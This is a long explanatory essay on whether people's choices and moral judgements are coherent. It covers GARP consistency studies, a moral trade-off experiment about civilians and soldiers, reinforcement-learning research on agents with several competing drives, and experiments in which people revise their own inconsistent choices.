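GARP tests give people many chances to contradict themselves. In a 2014 study by the economist Syngjoo Choi and colleagues, 1,182 Dutch adults each made 25 decisions about risk. Each time, they divided a budget between two accounts, knowing that a coin toss would decide which one paid out. The price of putting money in each account changed between decisions.

Choi and colleagues scored each person by how far the budgets would have to shrink before the contradictions disappeared. A perfectly consistent person scores 1. The shopper who bought bread and cheese would score 0.8, because each week she spent 10 when the other week's basket cost only 8. The Dutch adults averaged about 0.88, so most contradicted themselves somewhere, though usually by less than the shopper. People with higher scores tended to have more wealth, even compared with others of similar income and education.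 This is some evidence that incoherence makes people poorer, though Walasek and Brown thought there was little. It doesn't show that inconsistency cost anyone money, because people who find it hard to concentrate might both invest badly and answer carelessly.

James Andreoni and John Miller applied the test to generosity in 2002. They asked 176 students to divide tokens between themselves and another person, and varied how much a token was worth to each person. About nine in ten students never violated GARP. Nearly a quarter kept everything for themselves, which can't violate GARP because always taking as much as possible fits a single ranking. But most of the students who gave something away were consistent too, so a single ranking could reflect their concern for both themselves and others.

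### Civilians and soldiers

Guzmán and colleagues used the same method to study a conflict between moral values. They asked 1,745 American adults to imagine a war that country A is certain to win against country B. Country A can fight the enemy army with conventional weapons, or bomb civilians so that country B surrenders sooner and fewer soldiers die. In one version, 6 million soldiers are at risk and each civilian killed saves two soldiers. Participants chose one of four endings.

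| Civilians spared (millions) | Soldiers saved (millions) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 0 | 6 |

The two middle endings are compromises. Participants chose the ending they felt was morally right in each of 21 versions with different numbers. Each civilian killed saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers, depending on the version. Six versions offered only the two extreme endings.

Everyone answered all 21 versions twice, once for each of two stories. In the baseline story, the civilians opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other story, 845 people read that the civilians supported the war and 900 read that the soldiers had volunteered. 71% of participants chose a compromise in at least one of their two stories.

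It is easy to make inconsistent choices in this task. Suppose someone who sees the four endings above chooses to save 6 million soldiers and spare no civilians, rather than save 4 million soldiers and spare 1 million civilians. In another version, she could save 7 million soldiers and spare no civilians, but she chooses to save 3 million soldiers and spare 1 million civilians. No single ranking could produce both choices, because her second choice is worse than the ending she rejected the first time, and the ending she rejected the second time is better than her first choice.

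The table compares people's answers to the baseline story with those of simulated participants. The largest possible number of violations was 152.

| Group | Never violated GARP | Seven violations or fewer | Median violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Participants who chose compromises | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Participants who switched between extremes | 53% | 88% | 0 |
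| Simulated: random answers | about 0% | 1% | 61 |
| Simulated: other people's answers, mixed together | about 0% | 5% | 45 |
| Simulated: consistent, with one slip | 39% | 76% | 1 |

The overall figure of 71% somewhat overstates people's consistency, because it includes those who chose the same extreme every time and so could not fail. The 59% among people who chose compromises is more impressive. Most of the others came close, and the number of violations can exaggerate their mistakes. Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate this with the numbers from 0 to 101, ranked by size. Reversing only the pair 0 and 2 creates one circle, but reversing only 0 and 101 creates 100.

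### The rightness function

Guzmán and colleagues think that people have a moral trade-off system, which works outside awareness. When moral intuitions conflict, the system gives each possible ending a score for how right it is, and the person feels that the ending with the highest score is the right one. They call the scoring rule a rightness function. They estimated one from the participants' average answers. With slightly rounded figures, it is:

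rightness = √(w × civilians spared) + √((1 − w) × soldiers saved)

Here w is the weight on civilians, between 0 and 1. It was 0.61 in the baseline story, 0.49 when the civilians supported the war, and 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. The function gives the following results for the four endings.

| Civilians spared, soldiers saved (millions) | Score when w = 0.61 | Score when w = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
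| 3, 0 | 1.35 | 1.55 |
| 2, 2 | 1.99 | **1.90** |
| 1, 4 | **2.03** | 1.79 |
| 0, 6 | 1.53 | 1.10 |

The best outcome spares 1 million civilians when the soldiers are conscripts and 2 million when they are volunteers. If equal numbers of civilians and soldiers are going to survive, a civilian's life counts for about 1.25 times as much as a conscript's and twice as much as a volunteer's.

The square roots explain why people compromise. Each additional million survivors in a group adds less to the score than the one before, so saving some of both groups usually scores highest. Without the square roots, an extreme choice would nearly always score highest. At a weight of 0.61, that would mean sparing every civilian if each civilian death saved fewer than about 1.56 soldiers, and sacrificing them all if each death saved more.

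A simple rule can produce compromises that satisfy GARP, although Guzmán and colleagues claim that no fixed rule could. They also argue that nobody could stay consistent by reasoning, because she would have to keep track of up to 435 comparisons between endings. Suppose someone decides to save half the soldiers when each civilian death saves fewer than three, and three quarters when it saves more. Apart from small errors from rounding to whole millions, she will never violate GARP, and she doesn't need to remember any of her answers. Like the shopper who bought more of whichever food was cheaper, she saves relatively more soldiers when each one saved requires fewer civilian deaths. Any rule will satisfy GARP if the share of soldiers saved depends only on how many each civilian death saves, and never falls as that number rises.

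The participants' average answers looked much like what such a rule would produce. For any given number of soldiers saved per civilian death, they saved about the same share of soldiers however many were at risk, and they saved a larger share when each civilian death saved more soldiers. The simulated participants did badly because each mixed answers from many people, who may have followed different rules. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that most people followed a consistent rule for a quarter of an hour, but weaker evidence that a hidden system calculated the best outcome each time.

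### Greene's theory

Guzmán and colleagues designed the war dilemma to test Joshua Greene's theory of moral judgement. In *On the Wrong Track*, Kahane (2012) separates the theory into two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that automatic processes produce deontological judgements, which follow duties and prohibitions (for example, that it is wrong to push the man off the footbridge). The second is that controlled processes produce utilitarian judgements (for example, that pushing him is right because it saves more lives).

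In Greene's theory, an alarm-like emotional response makes pushing the man off the footbridge feel forbidden. In 2012, Greene and Fiery Cushman suggested that this prohibition can't be weighed against other concerns the way ordinary desires can, which would explain why the dilemma feels impossible to resolve. They called the idea speculative and asked for someone to test it.

If the thought of bombing civilians triggers such an alarm, people will either obey it and spare every civilian or override it and save as many lives as possible, and they will choose a compromise only by accident. Accidents would produce one or two compromises per person, but 85% of the people who chose any in a given story chose three or more. At least in this dilemma, most people could weigh the harm to civilians against the lives of soldiers.

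Greene replied in a 2023 letter, *The dual-process theory of moral judgment*, that his theory leaves room for compromises. According to *Reply to Greene* (Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues, 2023), he argued that it allows people to respond to the number of lives at stake, and he cited his earlier work with Amitai Shenhav on how people combine emotional reactions with judgements about consequences. Cosmides and colleagues answered that he had missed their main point, that people's compromises satisfied GARP. They said that Greene and Shenhav had studied only how acceptable people found extreme choices, and that their model couldn't predict how many civilians somebody would think it right to sacrifice.

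Greene can drop the claim that the alarm is non-negotiable and still hold that emotion and reasoning are separate processes. If emotion supplied the score for civilians and reasoning the score for soldiers, a person who added the two scores would behave exactly as the rightness function predicts. A GARP test can't show how many processes contributed to a total, just as it couldn't show whether the parent bought crisps from habit or foresight. But Cosmides and colleagues are right that Greene's theory doesn't explain how emotion and reasoning combine, so it gave no reason to expect consistent compromises.

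The dilemma may also not have triggered the alarm strongly. Guzmán and colleagues point out that bombing civilians has caused moral outrage in real wars. But Dale and Gawronski, in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, describe Greene's view that deontological judgements depend heavily on personal force, such as pushing a man by hand, and nobody in the war story has to touch anyone. A fairer test of the alarm would let people choose how hard to push, or how many people to push.

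Other evidence has weakened the theory's account of fast and slow thinking. If utilitarian judgements need deliberation, people should make fewer of them when rushed or distracted. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, combined 68 results covering 14,003 participants. The average effect was in the direction Greene predicted, but it was not statistically significant. Greene has since accepted that neither kind of judgement is reliably faster. He still thinks they come from different processes, because damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex makes people much more likely to give utilitarian answers, while damage to the hippocampus has the opposite effect.

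### Consistent values or consistent judgements?

The war experiment shows that most people can weigh two goods consistently within one story. Guzmán and colleagues think people build the rightness function on the spot for each situation and that it fades afterwards. If so, a person could judge consistently within the war story and within a story about a hospital, while giving lives quite different weights in each.

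People can change the weights between stories and still be coherent. Most people think it matters whether someone has agreed to take a risk, so they may treat a volunteer's death and a conscript's death as different outcomes. Participants also changed their answers in a sensible direction. Across the two stories, 69% never chose to let more civilians die when the civilians opposed the war than when they supported it, or more soldiers die when the soldiers were conscripts than when they were volunteers. Fewer than 1% of simulated participants met this standard. In *Is It Fair to Kill One to Save Five?*, people were less reluctant to sacrifice someone who was guilty of endangering the group, although they cared just as much about the outcome. But neither result shows that the weights would stay the same if only something irrelevant changed, such as the wording.

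Using only two goods also makes the test easier to pass. The parent who preferred job A to B, B to C and C to A didn't contradict herself in any two of her choices, because the circle needed all three. This can't happen when people divide a budget between only two goods. The economist Hugh Rose proved in 1958, for a close relative of GARP, that if no two such choices contradict each other, no larger set of them forms a circle. The experiments by Choi, by Andreoni and Miller, and by Guzmán all used two goods, so they could not have found a circle like the parent's that came from three competing concerns.

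In *Moral trade‐offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes*, Ahluwalia‐McMeddes, Moore and colleagues (2024) studied five moral values (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity). They asked 75 students to make 160 quick choices, such as whether it is worse to be cruel or selfish, and compared the ranking of values implied by each student's choices with the ranking from a standard questionnaire. On average, the two rankings agreed on roughly three quarters of the pairs of values. Some students' rankings matched perfectly, while at least one student's were almost reversed. The mismatches could mean that people's priorities depend on how they are asked about them, though some of the mismatch is probably measurement error, because the questionnaire measures some values poorly, especially care and fairness.

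A better test would follow the same people across several kinds of decision. Researchers could measure how much weight each person gives to bystanders in the war case, then in a hospital that must choose between two groups of patients, and then in the war case again six months later, keeping the number of lives and the degree of consent the same. The weights below are invented.

| | War, January | Hospital, January | War, July |
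|---|---|---|---|
| Person with steady values | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Person who judges each case afresh | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.80 |

Both people could pass GARP perfectly on each occasion. To allow for ordinary noise, researchers would repeat one test after a few days and measure how far the weights moved. They would also have to ask people what had changed in their lives, since someone whose brother joined the army in March would have a reason to weigh soldiers' lives differently in July.

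The test should include at least three goods, so that circular preferences can show up. Suppose the parent would give up two hours of her free time for one more hour with her child, and would pay £15 for an hour of free time. For small changes, she should be willing to pay about £30 for an hour with her child. If she would pay only £10, her rates of exchange are inconsistent, even if each stays the same for months. Researchers could then show her the three rates and ask which one she wanted to change.

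## Whether a divided mind learns and copes better than a unified one

A parent who learned that her three rates of exchange were inconsistent might wish that her mind had one goal instead of several competing ones. Some researchers think she would be worse off, because a mind whose parts have separate goals survives better or learns faster than one that judges everything by a single measure.

### Why nobody can switch off hunger

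Marvin Minsky once kept himself working when he was bored and sleepy by imagining that a rival called Professor Challenger was about to solve the same problem. This made him angry enough to continue, even though Challenger had never been interested in that kind of problem. In a passage from *The Society of Mind* quoted in *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, Minsky explained that he needed this trick because the part of his mind concerned with work could not directly turn off sleepiness and had to stir up anger instead.

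Minsky thought it was just as well that people cannot switch their feelings on and off at will. People who could turn off sleepiness would wear out their bodies, and people who could switch on anger would always be fighting. A species that could switch off hunger or pain would soon die out. He concluded that evolution must have removed the direct connections between parts of the mind, so people have to influence themselves through fantasies and promised rewards. These methods often fail because people break the bargains they make with themselves.

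Suppose the parent has a stomach ache on the morning of her presentation. If she could switch off the pain, she would probably do so, give the presentation, and find out that evening that her appendix had burst. Being unable to silence the pain protects her, but a mind with a single goal could also have a signal it can't silence. A pilot who wants only to land safely is still better off with an alarm he can't mute, since he may misjudge how fast he is flying. Minsky's argument is a good reason to limit what any one part of the mind can control, but a weaker reason for the parts to have separate goals.

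An economic model in *Resource Allocation in the Brain* includes a similar limit. A coordinator divides scarce energy among competing brain systems, each of which has private information about how much its task requires. The best rule caps what each system can get and lowers that cap when the other system requests more. If the parent were driving while her child told her a story, heavier traffic would reduce the energy available for following it. Neither system can take everything, even though the coordinator serves the brain as a whole.

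### Conflict in a brain with one purpose

In *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, Livnat and Pippenger (2006) showed mathematically that the best possible brain under physiological limits can contain "selfish" agents that conflict with one another, even when the whole system serves a single purpose. Natural selection could therefore produce inner conflict even if it acted only on whole animals. This result addresses a puzzle for evolutionary theory, because an animal that smoothly worked out its best action would seem to do better than one whose parts fight over it.

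An invented example shows how this is possible. Suppose no part of a bird's brain can keep track of both its energy reserves and nearby hawks. One part measures how much eating would improve the bird's chance of survival, and always pushes for eating with that strength. Another part does the same for hiding, and the stronger push wins. If the pushes are 6 for eating and 4 for hiding, the bird eats. When a hawk comes closer and the push for hiding rises to 9, the bird hides. Either part alone would kill the bird, since one would never hide and the other would never eat. Together they always pick the better action, so a brain that compared the two options in one place could not choose better.

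The bird's choices also fit a single ranking, so Livnat and Pippenger's finding is no reason to think that contradictory choices are useful. They showed only what can happen when a brain has certain limits. A brain without those limits could do at least as well with no conflicting parts, and it is still unclear how many of people's actual conflicts arose this way.

### One learner or four

In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) tested the idea in simulations. They put an artificial animal in a grid with four resources, such as food and water, each concentrated around a different corner. The animal could see only the squares next to it and the levels of its four bodily stores. Each store started at 0.5, had a target of 5, and lost 0.004 at every step. If the animal stayed in one corner, it filled one store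 while the others ran down. It had 30,000 steps to learn to keep all four stores near their targets.

Dulberg and colleagues compared two model-free designs, which learned from experience how much reward to expect from each of the four possible moves. The first was a single neural network rewarded for reducing a combined measure of all four needs. The second had four smaller networks, each rewarded for only one need. This divided agent added up the four networks' estimates for each move and took the move with the highest total. If the estimates were 3, 0, −1 and 1 for going north and 0, 2, 2 and 1 for going east, the totals would be 3 and 5, so the agent would choose east over north. The two designs were about the same size, with roughly 1.09 million adjustable parameters each.

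An agent that always takes the move with the highest estimated value may never find out that another move is better. Programmers usually deal with this by making it move at random for a while. Dulberg and colleagues started with entirely random moves and reduced the share to 1% over periods of different lengths, up to 10,000 steps. The single network did better with longer periods. The divided agent did well at every length, and it matched or beat the best single networks even when only 1% of its moves were random from the start.

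Dulberg and colleagues think the divided agent explored as a side effect of its conflicts. When the water network had the strongest preference, the agent moved towards water, and the food network learned what was there. People may learn in a similar way. The parent might go to a library only because her child wants to, and discover that it is a good place to work.

The divided agent's second advantage was that it handled disruption better. Halfway through, the experimenters fixed one store at 20, four times its target and higher than the networks had ever encountered. The divided agent kept the other three stores steady, while the single network let them drift and did not clearly recover. A larger study by the same group, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), again found that divided agents explored without outside help and coped with changing surroundings,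 and that they coped better than unified agents as the number of needs grew. The study suggests that these advantages may explain why people have so often described themselves as having several selves.

### Whether both agents had the same goal

The two designs differed in more than the number of networks. Let d stand for how far a store is from its target. Dulberg and colleagues rewarded each of the four separate networks for reducing d², but they rewarded the single network for reducing this combined drive:

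combined drive = √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴)

If two stores are each 4.5 from their targets and the other two are on target, the combined drive is √(410 + 410) = 28.6. The separate drives add up to 20.25 + 20.25 = 40.5.

The two measures can rank the same pair of situations in opposite orders, so they differ in more than scale. Lower numbers are better in every column of the table. The last column is the measure Dulberg and colleagues used to judge both agents.

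| Distances from target | Combined drive | Sum of separate drives | Sum of distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | √625 = 25 | 25 + 0 = 25 | 5 |
| 4 and 4 | √512 = 22.6 | 16 + 16 = 32 | 8 |

The combined drive ranks having both stores moderately low above having one very low, while the separate drives and the performance measure rank them the other way round. In such cases, the single network would score worse for doing what its reward had trained it to do.

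There are still good reasons to use a combined drive. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, defend it as a model of real animals. If later rewards count for less than earlier ones, an animal that maximizes the reward from reducing this drive will also keep the drive as low as possible over time. With suitable exponents, a severe need also makes the animal less interested in meeting its other needs, which fits how animals behave. With Dulberg and colleagues' exponents, food that moves a store from 2 units to 1 unit away from its target gives a reward of 3 if every other store is on target. If the animal's water store is 4 units from its target, the same food gives a reward of only about 0.46, so the animal will tend to drink first.

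This feature becomes a handicap when nothing can satisfy the severe need. The store that the experimenters fixed at 20 was always 15 from its target. Under the published formula, moving another store from 2 to 1 away from its target then earned the single network √(15⁴ + 2⁴) − √(15⁴ + 1⁴), or about 0.03, so it had almost no incentive to look after the other three needs. In the divided agent, the same improvement still earned 4 − 1 = 3. The single network may therefore have failed because of its formula, and a different formula might have prevented the failure without dividing the agent.

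The exploration result is harder to explain this way. The single network improved when it made more random moves, which suggests it had done badly at least partly because it explored too little. The researchers had also set the weight on future rewards to the value that suited the single network best. A cleaner comparison would reward a single network for reducing the sum of the four separate drives. If it still needed more random moves than the divided agent, the advantage would have to come from the division.

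### When several learners act as one

A divided agent can do as well as an ideal unified one, but only if its parts learn in the right way. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) studied agents built like the divided one above, in which each subagent has its own reward and an arbitrator picks the action with the highest total value. They found that such an agent learns the best behavior if its subagents use a method called Sarsa, but not if they use Q-learning. The methods differ in how a subagent estimates future reward. With Q-learning, it assumes the next action will be the best one for its own reward, while with Sarsa it uses the action the whole agent actually takes next.

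Suppose the parent has one subagent for work and one for her child, and these are the values of three ways to spend the day.

| Option | Work | Child | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work from home | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Go to the office | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Take the day off | 0 | 7 | 7 |

She has to arrange by eight o'clock to work from home. If she waits until nine, she can only go to the office or take the day off. Under Q-learning, the work subagent's estimate for waiting is 8, based on her going to the office, and the child subagent's is 7, based on her taking the day off. These add up to 15, more than the 10 for working from home, so she waits. At nine she goes to the office and gets only 8. She would make the same mistake every morning, because neither estimate accounts for the other subagent. Under Sarsa, both estimates are based on her going to the office, so waiting is worth 8 + 0 = 8 and she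 arranges to work from home.

In *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues call the first kind of planning egocentric and likewise find that it overestimates the value of situations in which the other parts of the agent disagree. Dulberg and colleagues' divided agent used Q-learning, so it could have made this mistake. The damage was probably small, because a reward lost half its weight with each step into the future and counted for 3% after five steps.

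The table also shows why the subagents should report how much they value every option. If each recommended only its favourite, one would recommend the office and the other a day off. Neither would recommend working from home, although it has the highest total.

When the subagents use Sarsa, the agent ends up choosing like a unified agent that maximizes the total reward, so its choices fit a single ranking however much its subagents disagree. The subagents also need a common scale, because the arbitrator's sum only makes sense if one unit of work is worth one unit of care for the child. Doubling all the rewards for work would give the office a score of 16, and the parent would go there instead of working from home.

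Division can also make learning easier by reducing what each part has to track. If each of four bodily stores has ten possible levels, a single learner faces 10,000 combinations, while four learners that each track one store face only 40 levels between them. Russell and Zimdars found such savings in some cases, but they aren't always available. A Sarsa subagent for food has to predict when thirst will determine the action instead, and it may need information about the water store to do so.

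Conflict can be harmful when nothing combines the parts' preferences. *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* describes a simulated network of agents that each tried to maximize its own benefit. Their conflicting interests usually prevented them from finding the arrangement with the greatest total benefit.

### Many needs and one reward

Some researchers doubt that a single total could represent an animal's goals. Hamidi and Deacon, in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025, revised 2026), start from a 2023 theorem by Bowling and colleagues, which gives five conditions that preferences must meet for a single reward to represent them. Two of these are completeness and independence. Independence requires that mixing the same third option into two others does not reverse the preference between them.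 Hamidi and Deacon argue that living things violate both conditions.

Hamidi and Deacon argue against completeness on the grounds that evolution produces different ways of living that nobody can rank. Grass and grasshoppers both survive, and neither is better than the other. This is true of species, but it has little bearing on whether one grasshopper can rank the options in front of it. To connect the two, Hamidi and Deacon cite theories in which patterns of brain activity compete and multiply within a single lifetime, as species do over many. But even if those theories are right, an animal could still rank the actions the process produced.

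Hamidi and Deacon's argument against independence is stronger. They accept that having many drives does not by itself rule out a single reward, because a fixed function can combine them into one number. If the importance of food depends on the season, the function can take the season into account. But they think the real difficulty is that bodies have lethal limits, so an animal may need to keep a danger below some level and not just weigh it against other things.

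Suppose an animal wants as much food as possible, as long as its average risk of being killed by a predator stays at or below 2%.

| Plan | Average food | Risk of death | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed in the open | 10 | 4% | No |
| Feed near the burrow | 2 | 0% | Yes |
| Choose at random, half the time each | 6 | 2% | Yes |

The random plan is the best of the three. But no single reward could make it better than both of the others, because its average reward would be halfway between theirs. If feeding in the open earned 10 points and feeding near the burrow earned 2, the random plan would earn 6 on average, so always feeding in the open would earn more.

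This is a valid objection to single rewards, but not to coherence. One could rank every plan within the limit by how much food it brings and put the rest below them in order of risk, which gives a complete and transitive ranking. Animals also probably don't have limits this strict, since it would be odd for one to accept a 2% risk of predators but starve to avoid a 2.1% risk. An animal trying only to survive would compare the danger from predators with the danger of starving, and its overall chance of survival could serve as a single measure. Yoshida and colleagues mention a proposal that the combined drive reflects this chance.

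Hamidi and Deacon also cite Dulberg and colleagues' simulations in favour of keeping objectives separate. But the divided agent's four drives were fixed functions, and adding them up would give the kind of single reward that Hamidi and Deacon concede is possible. The simulations are better evidence about how an agent should learn than about what a reward can represent. Another finding Hamidi and Deacon cite is that individual dopamine neurons signal different errors in predicting reward, each tied to particular features of the animal's situation. This too is better evidence about learning, because such neurons could help the brain learn at the same time what each of several features predicts, whether or not it later combines their signals.

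### Conflict that helps nobody

Evolution can also produce conflict that has no benefit for the animal. The biologist David Haig has argued that this happens because a child's genes come from two parents. Suppose a mother's next child will have a different father. A gene that her first child inherited from her has a one-in-two chance of being in the next child as well, while a gene from the first child's father has no chance. If extra feeding gives the first child 2 units of benefit and takes 5 from the half-sibling, the net benefit is 2 − 0.5 × 5 = −0.5 for the mother's gene and 2 for the father's. Natural selection can therefore favour genes that make a baby demand more when they come from the father, and genes that make it demand less when they come from the mother.

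Mice normally use only the father's copy of a gene that promotes growth before birth, and only the mother's copy of a gene that counteracts it. Haig has suggested that similar conflicts may affect behaviour and even divide people against themselves. The bird's two parts oppose each other because this helps it survive, whereas in Haig's cases two sets of genes oppose each other because selection favours different effects in each, and the child may gain nothing from the conflict.

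Other conflicts may be side effects of something useful. Benon and Daunizeau (2025) suggest that some irrational choices result from evolutionary pressure for circuits in the orbitofrontal cortex to tolerate damage. *Selection processes for subagents* raises the possibility that people have many separate drives only because evolution searches imperfectly and never reached a more unified design.

### What a unified mind would lose

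A divided agent's advantage in exploration helps it only while it is learning. Once it has learned what to do, a programmer could copy its choice in every situation into one long table, and an agent that followed the table would behave the same way. The copy would do worse only if its surroundings changed and it had to learn again. People's surroundings change constantly, so the advantage can last a lifetime. For example, the parent has to find out again which mornings are busy and when she can work once her child starts school.

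A unified mind could still get much of this benefit. Yoshida and colleagues point out that an animal with a combined drive can also find new places and surprises rewarding, which would make it explore without conflict between its needs. A mind can also divide the work of learning without dividing its goals. *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* reports that artificial agents learned a navigation task better, and coped better with new versions of it, when they had separate modules for separate functions, all serving the same task. In some of the systems that *Hierarchical motor control in mammals and machines* describes, a high-level controller sets goals for the parts below it, so each part has its own objective but the overall one takes priority.

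Livnat and Pippenger found that a mind with limited capacity may do best with some conflict among its parts, and every human mind has limited capacity. But the parent could keep this kind of division and still make coherent choices. She could go on learning separately how each kind of day affects her work and how it affects her child, feel the pull of both concerns, and still trade one against the other at the same rate every morning.

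## Whether people can remove the inconsistencies they notice

Suppose the parent notices that she doesn't trade work against her child at the same rate every morning. She can settle on one rate, decide that the mornings differ in a way that justifies different rates, or leave the inconsistency alone. Researchers have put people in this position by showing them their own conflicting choices, mostly between gambles for money, and inviting them to choose again.

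### Allais and Savage

At a conference in Paris in 1952, the economist Maurice Allais asked the statistician Leonard Savage to make some hypothetical choices, and Savage's answers violated a principle of his own theory of rational choice. In a well-known version of the problem, people choose between A and B, and then between C and D. One of 100 numbered tickets determines the prize.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
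|---|---|---|---|
| A | £1 million | £1 million | £1 million |
| B | Nothing | £5 million | £1 million |
| C | £1 million | £1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | £5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose A over B because A makes them rich for certain, and D over C because D offers a much larger prize at almost the same odds. This combination violates Savage's independence principle. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so under this principle they should not affect either choice. Without those tickets, A is identical to C, and B is identical to D. Savage thought it over, changed his answers and concluded that he had corrected an error. Allais thought the original answers were reasonable.

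In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people a problem of this kind. Those who broke the principle then read an argument for it, those who followed it read an argument against it, and everyone chose again. Breaking it was still the most common response. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, cite two larger experiments with the same result. In one of them, 147 people chose between gambles for real money. Sixty broke the principle before reading an argument and 61 did afterwards, because 32 people started following it and 33 stopped.

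People who reject independence on reflection are not necessarily incoherent, because independence requires more than a complete and transitive ranking. Someone who ranks the four gambles A, B, D, C, from best to worst, has such a ranking and would still make both of the choices Savage regretted.

### Second thoughts about retirement

*Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) examined several kinds of contradiction in 596 Cornell students' hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. The students sometimes saw the same gamble described in two ways. For example, winning a prize if two coins both land heads is the same as having a 25% chance of winning it. If a student chose differently in the two versions, the computer displayed both answers and asked whether it made sense to choose the same way or differently. The student could then change one answer, both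 or neither. Students whose preferences formed a circle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, could rank the options or decline to.

Of these students, 237 came back two to four weeks later and went through the procedure again. They changed conflicting answers 46.0% of the time, but changed answers that already agreed only 1.9% of the time, so they weren't revising just because they were asked. The share of possible circles that appeared in their choices fell from 38.1% at the start to 5.3% at the end of the second session, and the rate of other contradictions fell from 22.4% to 8.4%. They became more consistent on every principle except the one that outcomes which are no longer possible should not affect a choice.

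Students may still have taken a visible mismatch as a hint that they had made a mistake. The final figures also come from the end of a session in which the computer pointed out conflicts, so they don't show how consistent the students would have been a month later without prompting.

### Changing the choice or giving up the principle

Someone who notices that a choice conflicts with a principle can drop the principle instead of changing the choice. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked 110 people, mostly undergraduates, which rules they wanted their choices to follow. Accepting a rule meant that it would determine some of their choices, with real money at stake. About 85% accepted each of six standard rules. Participants then chose between gambles in 33 questions designed to tempt them into breaking the rules. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule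 they had accepted and their own choices, and could change either, both or neither.

Three of the rules must hold for any single ranking. The first is transitivity. The second is that dropping an option someone didn't choose shouldn't change their choice, so someone who picks tea from tea, coffee and juice should also pick tea from tea and coffee. The third is that people should make the same choice whenever they face the same question. The other three rules are independence, a rule closely related to independence, and a rule against taking a gamble with worse odds of a good prize. The table groups the results by these two sets of rules and leaves out a few conflicts that people dealt with in some other way.

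| Rules | Conflicts | Changed the choice | Gave up the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for a single ranking | 156 | 75% | 2% | 17% |
| The other three | 312 | 32% | 18% | 48% |
| All six | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

When people's choices could not have come from one ranking, they usually changed a choice and almost never gave up the rule they had broken. They were much more willing to leave conflicts of the other kind unresolved, perhaps because they disagreed with the rules involved or because those rules are harder to understand.

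To check that people were not just obeying whatever rule they saw, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, take C over A". Only about 10% accepted these. When people accepted an opposite rule and then broke it, they changed their choices to match it in 20% of cases and dropped the rule in 35%.

Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the data one rule at a time and found that people clearly favoured the sensible rule over its opposite only for transitivity and for dropping an option. The comparison for repeated questions had little chance of showing a preference, since it included only seven conflicts with the opposite rule. Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online experiment with 451 Americans, testing only the rule about dropping an option. People who had accepted the rule and broken it corrected an average of 21% of their violations,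 compared with 7% for the opposite rule. By the same measure, people in the original laboratory had corrected about 71%.

Inattention probably explains part of this drop. In the online experiment, 78% accepted the sensible rule and 51% accepted its opposite, so at least 29% accepted both, although the two contradict each other. Tiredness may matter too. In a version of the laboratory experiment with more conflicts, people left 33% unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last. People who notice a conflict and have the energy to resolve it seem to do so more often than these averages suggest.

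### People who meant it

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion with a modified version of this experiment. They left out the absurd rules, whose presence might have made the standard ones look better than they are, and let people revisit all their choices, including those that didn't conflict with a rule. They also picked gambles that give people a reason to break the rules. In this pair of gambles, each column is an event with the probability shown.

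| | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Gamble 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

The first gamble has better odds, because both give a 20% chance of €30 but the first gives a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%. Yet if the event in the last column happens, anyone who took the first gamble gets nothing and can see that the second would have paid €30. Someone who hates that kind of regret may take the second.

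Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person later endorsed the rule and changed her choices to fit it, and intentional if she did neither. Roughly 70% of the violations they could classify were intentional. They could also classify almost half of the participants, of whom 24% never broke a rule, 24% broke rules only by mistake, and 52% broke at least one on purpose.

The two experiments treat inaction differently. Herweg and colleagues count anyone who rejected a rule at the start and then changed nothing as an intentional violator, even if the person did nothing out of boredom. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed participants only conflicts with rules they had accepted, so people who had rejected a rule were never asked to reconsider. Nielsen and Rehbeck's figures therefore leave out the people most likely to reject the rules, while Herweg and colleagues' figures may include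 people who never thought about the rules.

Like the dinner guest who leaves the last apple, someone who avoids regret may have no inconsistency to remove. For her, getting nothing when she could have had €30 may be a worse outcome than just getting nothing.

### Training without prompting

Accepting a rule did little to help people follow it. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants broke the rules they had accepted 30% of the time and those they had rejected 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. They made corrections only after someone pointed out a particular conflict.

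Professional philosophers spend years looking for conflicts of this kind, but this does not seem to make their own judgements more consistent. In 2015 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported an experiment that used a famous problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, and another has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Most people prefer the certain programme. But if they read instead that 400 people will die under it, most prefer the gamble, although the outcomes are the same. The wording influenced philosophers about as much as it did other academics.

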